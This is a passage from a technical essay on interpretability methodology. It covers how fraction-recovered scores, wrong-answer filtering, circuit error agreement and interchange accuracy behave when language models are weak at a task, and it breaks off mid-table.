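The new measures don't help when the total effect is small because its components are small and point in the same direction. If the head in the worked example contributes 0.15 and everything else contributes another 0.15, the head's magnitude share is still 50%. If both effects were pure noise of the same size, the share would also average 50%. Sium and colleagues also note that the result depends on how researchers divide the pathways, since splitting one path into two opposing parts increases the combined magnitude. This matters a lot in a transformer, where a researcher can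 choose heads, neurons or whole layers. Sium and colleagues recommend reporting the direct and indirect effects alongside both measures.

### The same problem in AI agents

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found the problem in a plan to measure which steps of an AI agent's work cause its final decision. The total effect of a step is the average change in the outcome when the step is redone at random and later steps respond, with their own randomness held fixed. The direct effect is the change when the later steps are forced to repeat what they originally did. The mediated effect is the difference between the two, and Mahale had planned to rank steps by their mediated share:

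mediated share = |total − direct| / |total|

If the direct and total effects have opposite signs, this becomes

1 + |direct| / |total|

which is always above 1. A step that works only through later steps has a share of exactly 1, so a step with conflicting effects outranks it.

In Mahale's example, a retrieval step produces a 0 or a 1, and a later step usually copies it. The outcome is 0.2 times the first value minus 0.8 times the second. In the original run both values are 1, so the outcome is −0.6. Redoing the retrieval gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the later step copies the new value, the average outcome is −0.3, a total effect of +0.3. If the later step stays at 1, the average is −0.7, a direct effect of −0.1. The mediated effect is therefore 0.4, which is 4/3 of the total effect. In practice, a retrieved document could support approving an application but also cause a later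 check to raise a flag.

Mahale rejects reducing 4/3 to 1 because that would make a conflicted step look like a pure mediator. The revised rule defines a share only when the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. Without the size condition, a direct effect of 0.45 and a total effect of 0.30 would give a mediated share of 50%, even though the mediated effect has the opposite sign. Any study using the rule must report how many steps it excludes.

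Mahale also excludes steps whose total effect is below a fixed minimum, and counts them separately from the conflicted ones. The earlier code had given inactive steps a share of 0, as if their influence were entirely direct. In a test on synthetic data, the new rule excluded 80 of 240 steps, all inactive, and a rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Mahale doesn't treat the correlation as a finding, but the change shows how much the handling of small denominators can affect a result.

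A total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step is inactive either. In another of Mahale's examples, the decisive step has a total effect of exactly zero on about one run in ten, because its effect through the later step cancels its direct effect, which has a magnitude of 0.25.

### What the usual repairs change

The table applies several repairs to the worked example.

| Treatment | Strong condition | Weak condition |
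|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, no repair | 5% | 50% |
| Keep prompts with a total effect above 0.5 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Keep prompts with a total effect above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 4.7% | 40% |
| Limit each prompt's ratio to 0–1, then average | 8% | 11% |
| Add 0.5 to the average total effect | 4.3% | 19% |

Dropping prompts with small total effects removes the extreme ratios but changes which prompts the result describes. The filter in the second row, which resembles the one in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, keeps 89% of prompts in the strong condition and 46% in the weak one, where it removes every wrong answer. This raises the average total effect in the weak condition from 0.3 to 2.0, so most of the apparent difference between the conditions disappears. The 7.4% is a valid estimate for prompts that the model answers correctly and fairly confidently, but not for the weak condition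 as a whole. The filter in the third row keeps 80% of the weak condition's prompts, including confident mistakes, which still cancel much of the total effect.

Any such filter should use only the clean and corrupted runs, with a threshold chosen before patching. Papers should report the share of prompts kept in each condition alongside the result. A filter based on total effect may also discard prompts where large opposing effects cancel, and these could be the most informative prompts about a weak model.

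Clipping ratios to the range from 0 to 1 keeps all the prompts but records overshoots as 1 and harmful effects as 0. It also makes inactive components look useful. If a patch has ratios of −0.4 and 0.4 on two prompts, their average is 0, but clipping each ratio first raises the average to 0.2. Clipping only the final average avoids this bias but still hides overshoot and harm.

One attraction of clipped scores is that they allow guarantees that don't assume a normal distribution. For independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of n scores within

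√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true mean with at least 95% confidence. For 400 prompts, this is 6.8 percentage points. The margin grows in proportion to the range of possible scores, so it is infinite for a ratio without limits. Clipping makes the inequality usable again, but the guarantee then covers the average clipped score and not the fraction recovered.

A researcher who measures probabilities can instead bound the numerator and denominator separately, since a change in probability is always between −1 and 1. Suppose a patch recovers 15 percentage points of a 30-point total effect over 400 prompts. With joint confidence of at least 95%, both averages are within 14.8 points of their true values, so the fraction recovered is between 0.4% and 196%. If the total effect were 10 points, its range would include zero and the fraction would have no bound. These bounds are valid but too loose to be of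 much use when the model is weak at the task.

Adding a constant c to the denominator reduces the fraction most where the total effect is smallest. A perfect patch no longer scores 100%, because its score is

total effect / (total effect + c)

With c = 0.5, this is 86% in the strong condition and 38% in the weak one. If ratios are computed prompt by prompt and total effects can be negative, the constant doesn't prevent extreme values, because a total effect of −0.5 now gives a denominator of zero. Adding the constant to the absolute total effect avoids a zero denominator but changes what the ratio's sign means on prompts with a negative total effect.

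The amount recovered and the total effect can be reported separately, without dividing one by the other. With the standard errors used above, the amount recovered is 0.15 logits (interval 0.05–0.25) in both conditions, while the total effect is 3.0 (2.8–3.2) in the strong condition and 0.3 (0.1–0.5) in the weak one. When the total effect is clearly different from zero, a ratio of means with a Fieller or paired bootstrap interval can accompany them.

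## Excluding weak conditions and wrong answers

Many researchers avoid small total effects by excluding the cases that produce them. Some drop whole conditions in which the model does badly, while others drop only the prompts it answers wrongly. There are good reasons for both exclusions, but they change what the results describe, and the change is largest when the model is weak.

### Dropping whole conditions

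Mueller and colleagues write that, for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, "the model generally should be able to perform the task well", on both the original and the counterfactual prompts. If a model can't do a task, there may be no mechanism to find, and any effect of patching may come from something else, such as a bias toward the letter B.

The benchmark paper reports clean accuracy for 24 combinations of model and task but scores circuits for only 12. It leaves out arithmetic in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 because those models split numbers into digits. The other eight omitted combinations have low clean accuracy, but no single cut-off on greedy accuracy reproduces the selection. The benchmark includes Llama-3.1 on indirect objects, with a greedy accuracy of 0.71, but omits Qwen-2.5 on the easy science questions, at 0.73. With ranked-choice scoring, Llama-3.1's accuracy is 1.00, and any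 cut-off between 0.73 and 0.79 would reproduce the selection. A competence threshold therefore means little unless the paper also states the scoring rule.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a more specific reason to prefer a strong model, because they wanted to know whether circuit analysis works on large models. They studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and chose multiple-choice questions partly because smaller versions can't answer them. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question.

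| Parameters | Scored by answer letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model does better than chance only when scored by answer text, which suggests that it can identify some correct answers but not the matching letters. Lieberum and colleagues checked this with questions that need no knowledge, asking only which option matches a given word. The two smaller models scored at chance, and their loss equalled that of an even guess among the four letters, so they predicted that the answer would be a letter but not which one.

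This is a strong reason to exclude the smaller models from a study of how a model picks the right letter, but it would be a weaker reason to exclude the 7-billion-parameter model from a study of how models recall the answers.

A threshold can also exclude a mechanism that exists but is still too weak to produce correct answers. Baherwani and colleagues patched Pythia checkpoints that still lacked a skill and learned from them how the models acquire it. A threshold would have ruled out this work.

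### Dropping prompts the model gets wrong

Part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a model's activations correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit in addition. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces the activations thought to encode the carried 1 with those from 30 + 47, where the carried digit is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues discard an example if the model gets the original prompt or any of the counterfactual prompts used wrong.

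The filter makes failures easier to interpret. If the model wrongly answers 41 to 17 + 25 before the swap, its failure to answer 32 afterward is weak evidence against the proposed algorithm. Researchers have nevertheless tested such swaps on inputs that the Alpaca model gets wrong, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that their benchmark could be extended to explain failures.

The filter can remove a lot of data. Mueller and colleagues use three counterfactual versions of each of the easy science questions. One moves the correct answer, one changes the option letters, and one does both.

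| | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 79% | 93% |
| Answer moved | 78% | 93% |
| Letters changed | 57% | 86% |
| Both changed | 55% | 85% |
| All four correct, if independent | 19% | 63% |
| Highest possible share with all four correct | 55% | 85% |

Because all four are versions of the same question, a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right, so the true shares are probably above the independent estimates. But even the highest possible share for Gemma-2 is below 57%, the lowest possible share for Llama-3.1. Filtering leaves a smaller and more selective part of the weaker model's data.

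### How many correct answers are guesses

Correct answers from a weak model include many lucky guesses. If the model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, as the chance correction for accuracy assumes, the share of its correct answers that are guesses is

(1 − accuracy) / [(k − 1) × accuracy]

| Accuracy | Guesses among correct answers, two options | Guesses among correct answers, four options |
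|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 67% | 22% |
| 40% | below chance | 50% |
| 30% | below chance | 78% |

A model with 40% accuracy on four-option questions answers 20% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 20% correctly by random guessing. If only correct answers are kept, the mechanism under study may have done nothing useful on half of the remaining prompts.

Patching usually needs two prompts. If a researcher requires correct answers to both and accuracy is 30%, only 9% of pairs remain when the answers are independent, or 18 pairs out of 200. The model can answer only 6.7% of the questions without guessing, so only about 5% of the pairs that pass involve no guessing. If the two prompts are versions of one question, and the model can either answer both without guessing or must guess on both, 12.5% of pairs pass and just over half of those involve no guessing.

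Testing each question in several versions removes lucky guesses faster. At 40% accuracy, the model guessed on 50% of the questions it answered correctly in one version, 20% of those it answered correctly in two, and 6% of those it answered correctly in three. These figures assume that the model guesses independently each time. A model that always guesses B will pass every version of a question whose answer is B, unless the correct letter changes between versions.

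Real models also have partial knowledge and rules of thumb. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 facts behind an influential claim about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The original researchers had kept only facts that the model completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably used shortcuts for 510 of them, such as inferring a person's country from their name, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

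They then built separate samples of confident recall, shortcuts and guesses. They counted a prediction as a guess if it was not among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. When they restored clean activations, the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject had a clear peak in importance only for recall. For guesses, the late layers at the last token mattered most.

A mixture of the three samples, 67% of it shortcuts and guesses, still showed the recall pattern. Saynova and colleagues suggest that recall may dominate because the model is more confident on those prompts. They don't treat the result as proof that the earlier finding came from such a mixture, and their recall sample supports that finding. But the experiment shows that an average can clearly show a mechanism that the model doesn't use on most of the sample.

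### Selecting on the outcome

Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly can make a component look useful when it isn't, because the components under study help produce the answers used to select the prompts.

Suppose a head's contribution to the logit difference varies at random across prompts, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of everything else. Let the clean logit differences have the same distributions as in the worked example. Mean ablation removes the head's contribution, so its average effect over all prompts is zero. The average effect is different once the prompts are split by whether the model was right:

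| | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Head's average contribution, all prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Head's average contribution, correct prompts | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Share of the average logit difference on correct prompts | 2% | 21% |

The filter keeps more of the prompts where the head happens to help, because the model is more likely to get those right. In the weak condition, a researcher could wrongly conclude that a head with no consistent role supplies a fifth of the preference for the right answer. Checking the head's average contribution on the wrong prompts, which is −0.45, would expose the error.

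Filtering out wrong answers also changes the mix of prompts. In the data that Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected from GPT-2 small, 15% of the indirect-object prompts mention "the keys", but only about 1% of the correctly answered ones do. An analysis of only the correct answers would therefore contain little evidence of what makes these prompts hard.

Excluding wrong answers changes the mix of questions differently in each condition. Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions in each of two formats, with 90% accuracy in the first and 40% in the second. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 180 questions in the first format and 80 in the second, and at least 100 of the 180 are missing from the smaller set. A difference in patching effects could then come from the format or from the questions. To hold the questions constant, the researcher can compare only those that the model gets right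 in both formats, between 60 and 80 of them. These will tend to be the easy ones and may still include lucky guesses.

### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should give the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this with two scores:

- correct agreement: among prompts the model answers correctly, the share on which the circuit gives the same answer;
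- error agreement: among prompts the model answers wrongly, the share on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The model and the circuit both choose from a fixed list of candidates. The researchers studied indirect objects in GPT-2 small, argument names in the small Python-documentation transformer, and six task-model combinations from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The six are hard science questions in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, easy science questions in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and subtraction in Llama-3.1.

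GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit and circuits from three automated methods. With mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there were only two candidate names, it chose the right one on the other 84.8%.

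Errors are so rare here that overall agreement hides the problem. A rule that always picks the right name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors. Average faithfulness can also hide the problem when the model is weak. In the weak condition of the worked example, a circuit that produced a logit difference of exactly 0.3 on every prompt would have 100% faithfulness and 100% correct agreement, but zero error agreement, even though the model is wrong on 44% of prompts.

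The next table gives results for the manual circuits and for those found with EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. The last column compares prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it answered wrongly, using only those with similar margins, as explained below.

| Task and circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap with matched margins |
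|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, manual | Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 80.1 points |
| | Altered prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% | 31.3 |
| | Learned constant | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 88.2 |
| Indirect objects, EAP-IG | Average | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 39.5 |
| | Altered prompt | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% | 21.6 |
| | Learned constant | 0.985 | 99.8% | 44.0% | 46.5 |
| Python, manual | Average | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 37.1 |
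| | Altered prompt | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 4.4 |
| | Learned constant | 0.998 | 81.6% | 42.5% | 34.8 |
| Python, EAP-IG | Average | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | −12.6 |
| | Altered prompt | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% | −9.0 |
| | Learned constant | 1.043 | 89.9% | 60.0% | 25.9 |

For the EAP-IG circuit on the Python task, the gap vanishes or reverses with two of the three replacements. The model for this task is the weaker one, with errors on 35% of prompts. But a small gap isn't always a good sign. The manual Python circuit has a much smaller gap with altered prompts than with averages, mainly because it reproduces far fewer of the correct answers with altered prompts.

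All three automated search methods on the indirect-object task tried to match the model's full output distribution, so they didn't explicitly favour right answers. The model was wrong on only about 1% of the prompts in that search, which could explain part of the gap between how well the circuits reproduced its correct answers and its errors. But circuits can reproduce errors less well even when errors are common. Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4% of the hard science questions used to find its circuits, and the circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and 54.4% of its errors.

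In a separate experiment on indirect objects, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on errors to half of the total in the search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Close calls and missing heads

A model's margin between answers may be smaller when it is wrong, so small differences between the circuit and the model flip more of its errors than of its correct answers. In the strong condition of the worked example, the average margin is 3.3 logits on correct prompts and 0.9 in favor of the wrong answer on wrong ones. In the weak condition, the averages are much closer, at 1.7 and 1.5.

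Zhang and colleagues therefore paired correct and wrong prompts that had about the same difference between their two highest candidate logits. On indirect objects, a gap in agreement between correct and wrong prompts remained for all four circuits and all three replacements. On the science questions, matching often shrank the gap. For the Llama-3.1 circuit with 2% of the edges on the hard questions, agreement was 80.0% over all correct prompts but only 46.7% over the matched ones, below the 54.9% for wrong prompts. Gemma-2 still had gaps of 15–21 points on the easy questions at three larger circuit sizes. Close calls between the top two candidates therefore account for much of the gap in some settings but little of it in GPT-2 small.

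Some of a weak model's errors that a circuit fails to reproduce may come from a simple bias. For Qwen-2.5 on the hard science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to each answer option's logit in the circuit's output. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The constants do not show which components produce the bias.

To find what the manual indirect-object circuit lacked, the researchers searched for extra heads that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. They kept 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the prompt. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

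| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With the selected heads | 98.93% | 75.1% |
| With a constant bias towards the subject's name | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| With random heads (median) | not given | 29.3% |

The controls matter because adding any heads brings a circuit closer to the full model. The best random extension reached 41.3%, well short of 75.1%. The extended circuit gained agreement on 137 errors but lost it on 106 correct answers, so overall agreement barely improved. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.5 points.

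Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed removed the correction on 68 of these. The object therefore seems to affect how well these heads steer the model away from the subject's name. This fits the high failure rate on "the keys", although that earlier count included answers that weren't names. Studying only correct prompts would probably have missed this influence.

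### Raising competence instead

A researcher can change the prompt to try to improve the model's performance in a weak condition instead of discarding the condition. However, the new prompt may lead the model to use a different mechanism.

Worked examples in the prompt are the most common method. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) presents evidence that they can strengthen an existing mechanism. The task was to complete patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. For patterns that repeat the first word, Gemma-2 2B was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten.

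Many of the most important heads were the same at every number of examples, but their effects grew by up to eight times, from 0.9 to 7.4 logits. When Wessel copied these heads' activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. Copying activations from the same number of random other heads lowered it to 9%. The overlap was weaker in Qwen-3 4B, where in two of the three stages only one of the top five heads stayed in the top five at every number of examples.

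However, these results compare one-example prompts with ten-example prompts, so they don't show that a model uses the same heads with examples as without them. Without an example, the model can't tell from the prompt which word to repeat, so its 1% accuracy there is not a failure to apply a known rule.

Other evidence suggests that models use additional components when the prompt contains examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and found that performance with a few examples depends mainly on heads that encode which task the examples demonstrate. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes about twenty heads that write the class of each example sentence into its label, so that the model can look it up later. A prompt without labelled examples has no labels where these heads could store this information.

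Prompting a model with instructions instead of examples can change which heads contribute most to representing the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt. The two sets shared only seven heads in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in two 8-billion-parameter ones. Mueller and colleagues note that learning from examples is hard to separate from the task itself, and that many studies leave examples out for this reason.

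Selecting easier items leaves the prompt's format unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues used only the six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find. They found largely the same important components on questions that needed no knowledge. This supports using easy items to study how the model picks an answer letter, but those questions can't show how it recalls a difficult fact.

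Restricting the permitted answers gives Llama-3.1 a perfect score on indirect objects. This leaves the prompt and the model's computation unchanged, but the researcher is now studying how the model chooses between two names rather than how it comes to write a name at all. Restriction helps much less when the model can't distinguish the options, as with GPT-2 small on the science questions.

If a researcher adds examples or simplifies the items, the best way to check whether the mechanism stays the same is to patch the same components in the original and improved conditions. Similar component rankings, together with successful patches between the two conditions, would support a shared mechanism, but better accuracy alone would not.

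### Reporting all, correct and wrong prompts

It is fairest to report results for all prompts, for those the model answers correctly, and for those it answers incorrectly, with the number of prompts in each group. The groups should be based on the unmodified model's answers and stay the same for every circuit and ablation, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The table reports the worked example this way, with 400 prompts per condition, where restoring the head adds 0.15 logits everywhere.

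| | Prompts | Clean logit difference | Logits added | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all | 400 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Strong, correct | 373 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Strong, wrong | 27 | −0.9 | 0.15 | −17% |
| Weak, all | 400 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Weak, correct | 224 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 9% |
| Weak, wrong | 176 | −1.5 | 0.15 | −10% |

The separate rows show the opposite preferences that produce the 50%. Reporting only the correct answers would hide the negative values. It would also make the two conditions look more alike, as the filters on total effect discussed earlier do.

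For circuits, the corresponding figures are correct agreement and error agreement. With more than two candidate answers, a circuit can fail to reproduce the model's error either by giving the right answer or by making a different mistake, so it is also useful to report how often it does the latter.

In conditions where the model is strong, it may make too few errors to estimate error agreement reliably. Llama-3.1 made 56 errors on subtraction and seven on addition. If the true agreement is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 6.7 percentage points for subtraction and 19 points for addition. Zhang and colleagues left addition out of their study for this reason.

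Weak conditions may have too few correct pairs. Wessel reports that on one letter-pattern task, requiring correct answers left no usable pairs after one example and only four after two. A paper should give the count after each filter, such as 400 pairs at the start, 120 with a correct original prompt and 36 with both prompts correct. It should also list any conditions it dropped, with their clean accuracy, chance level, scoring rule and the threshold they missed.

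## Interchange accuracy when the model makes errors

Mueller and colleagues discard a model's wrong answers before testing whether it follows a particular algorithm. Researchers who keep the wrong answers have to interpret scores well below 100%, because the proposed algorithm usually solves the task perfectly and the model doesn't. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of such tests is mostly right or could be completely misleading.

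### A worked swap

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Meta's LLaMA. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should answer "Yes" if the amount is in the range and "No" otherwise. One hypothesised algorithm has a single intermediate variable, "left":

left = (amount > lower bound)

answer = left and (amount < upper bound)

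An interchange intervention takes the variable's value from one prompt (the source) and inserts it while the algorithm processes another (the base).

| | Range | Amount | Left | Below upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | false | true | No |
| Source | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | true | false | No |
| Base with "left" from source | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | true | true | Yes |

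The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network, replacing the activations that supposedly encode "left" in the base run with those from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "Yes". Neither prompt on its own has that answer, so the network can't pass the test by giving the answer to one of them.

interchange accuracy = swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

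### Learning which activations to swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

answer = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher assumes that h₁ encodes x₁ and copies its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true values and predicts "true". The network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and outputs "false". Across swaps of either variable between every ordered pair of inputs, the network's output matches the algorithm's in 30 of 32 cases. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20°, the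 new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂, and all 32 match.

Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to find their disputed directions, learns such a rotation. If P is the projection onto the learned subspace, each swap sets the activation to

h = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Gradient descent adjusts the subspace so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues' version also learns how many dimensions to swap.

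A model that answers every input correctly can still have an interchange accuracy below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another small network that gets all four inputs right but has an interchange accuracy of 81.25%, because six of the 32 swaps fail.

### Why errors usually limit the score

Suppose the hypothesis is correct and each swap transfers exactly the intended variable. If the model handles the new combination of values as it would an ordinary prompt, it still makes its usual share of mistakes. The hypothesized algorithm always predicts the right answer, so interchange accuracy equals task accuracy. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a correct hypothesis would score about 85%.

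This limit is strict only when the base and the source are the same prompt. Such a swap changes nothing, so a wrong answer stays wrong whatever subspace the researcher chose. With 1,000 inputs, these self-swaps make up 0.1% of all ordered pairs. On other pairs, a swap can correct a mistake. For example, if Alpaca wrongly judges that 3.60 is below 3.50, a source prompt with an easier comparison could supply a clearer value. Wu and colleagues note that interchange accuracy can occasionally exceed task accuracy because a swap puts the model in a better state.

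An algorithm that includes the model's mistakes could also have an interchange accuracy above the model's task accuracy. If a model's only fault were to ignore the cents in the lower bound, an algorithm with the same fault could reach 100% interchange accuracy. But an algorithm that explains nothing can also reach 100%. If its only variable is the model's own final answer, swapping the whole final state will always succeed.

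Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both how often a hypothesis's swaps succeed and how much the hypothesis explains. They assign each input to the algorithm that fits it best, and define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs assigned to algorithms other than a trivial one that does the whole computation in one step. They tested this on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to solve two tasks perfectly. In one comparison on a logic task with 64 inputs, each single algorithm covered at most half the inputs without a failed swap, while a combination of algorithms covered 75%.

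The same swaps determine both the assignments and the score, so some of the gain could be overfitting. The risk is greater with a weak model because the procedure could assign each mistake to whichever algorithm happens to predict it. Testing the assignment rule on new inputs would show whether it describes the model.

### The Alpaca results

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the price task perfectly. One checks the lower bound first, as in the worked swap, and another checks both bounds separately. A third computes the midpoint of the range and compares the amount's distance from that midpoint with half the range's width. The fourth passes the whole range to the final step as a single variable.

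They kept the range between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ranges. They searched seven layers at each token from the start of the amount to the end of the prompt, and used 1,000 test examples. The table gives the highest score at any layer and token. The correlations compare the scores across all layers and tokens with those from the main experiment.

| Test | Task accuracy | Highest interchange accuracy | Correlation with main experiment |
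|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.85 | 0.90 | |
| Both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 | |
| Midpoint | 0.85 | 0.70 | |
| Whole range | 0.85 | 0.72 | |
| Both bounds, correct inputs only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Both bounds, wrong inputs only | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Lower bound, one fixed range | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Lower bound, same subspace on a new range | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Both bounds, irrelevant sentence added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
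| Both bounds, "True" and "False" as answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Reporting the highest of many scores, from the best of three random seeds, somewhat overstates accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is about one percentage point, so 0.86 is indistinguishable from the task accuracy of 0.85. Neither selection nor sampling error explains the gap of at least 14 points between the good and poor hypotheses. The transfer tests are even stronger evidence, because a subspace that worked only by exploiting details of the training prompts should fail when the range or the answer words change.

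### What the wrong inputs show

Wu and colleagues point out that 0.71 is far above the task accuracy of zero on inputs Alpaca gets wrong, and that the scores have a similar pattern across layers and tokens. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and may narrowly miss the right answer.

Zero is too low a baseline, however. When there are only two answers and the model is wrong on the base prompt, it already gives the answer that a swap predicts whenever the swap should change the right answer. Let a be task accuracy and f the share of swaps that should change the right answer. A swap with no effect then scores

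a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

A swap that leaves the model's answer unchanged scores 1 − f on average on inputs the model gets right and f on inputs it gets wrong, where f is the fraction of swaps that should change the answer. As a control, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one. For the two-bounds algorithm, the learned rotation scored 0.83 at one token in layer 10, and the random one scored 0.53 at the same location. If the random swaps left every answer unchanged, f was about 0.46.

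| Inputs | Estimated score if swaps do nothing | Highest score with learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Correct only | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Wrong only | 0.46 | 0.71 |

On this estimate, the score on wrong inputs is about 25 points above the baseline, compared with 34 points on correct inputs. The true baseline could differ, because random swaps may change some answers and f may not be the same for wrong inputs.

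A gain of that size supports part of Wu and colleagues' reading. A successful swap shows that the layers after it use the variable as expected, but not that the earlier layers computed the variable normally on the prompt Alpaca got wrong. The 0.84 correlation is also hard to interpret alone, because the same layers and tokens might have the most influence on "Yes" and "No" under any hypothesis. The correlation between the patterns for the good and poor hypotheses would be a useful comparison.

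Later work suggests that at least some errors involve a weak or missing variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, take the activations that encode a variable on a new prompt and insert them into prompts the model answers correctly. They then check how strongly the swap reproduces the model's own answer to the new prompt. When the swap reproduces that answer only weakly, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

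The tests of the method covered five tasks, including a version of the price task with changes such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If errors always involved the same variable at full strength, the method would have little to detect. Alpaca's errors may therefore be a mixture of near misses and cases where the mechanism doesn't work properly.

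### High scores from an untrained LLaMA

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights and near-zero accuracy on the task. Interchange accuracy ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. The 3-point difference is weak evidence of any structure, because the standard error with 1,000 examples is about 1.5 points and 69% was the best result among several tokens.

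The search found subspaces that pushed the model towards "Yes" or "No" regardless of which was right. It could also find subspaces that made the model favour "dog" and "give" instead. The score fell to 0% on all the robustness checks, and on a LLaMA with different random weights.

This control makes Alpaca's transfer results more convincing, but it also shows that a model can score about 70% with near-zero task accuracy and no mechanism for the task. A simple check is to score swaps where the expected answer is "Yes" separately from those where it is "No", then average the two scores. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, no matter how often that answer is the expected one.

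### Rescaling by task accuracy

To colour their maps of scores, Wu and colleagues rescale interchange accuracy between the score of a dummy classifier, which always gives the most frequent answer, and the model's task accuracy:

rescaled score = (interchange accuracy − dummy) / (task accuracy − dummy)

They also describe a version that uses the random rotation as the lower limit. Random rotations score about 0.50 for the two good hypotheses and 0.60 for the poor ones. The table compares the two versions, assuming the dummy's 0.66 applies to all four hypotheses.

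| Hypothesis | Interchange accuracy | Rescaled from random rotation | Rescaled from dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
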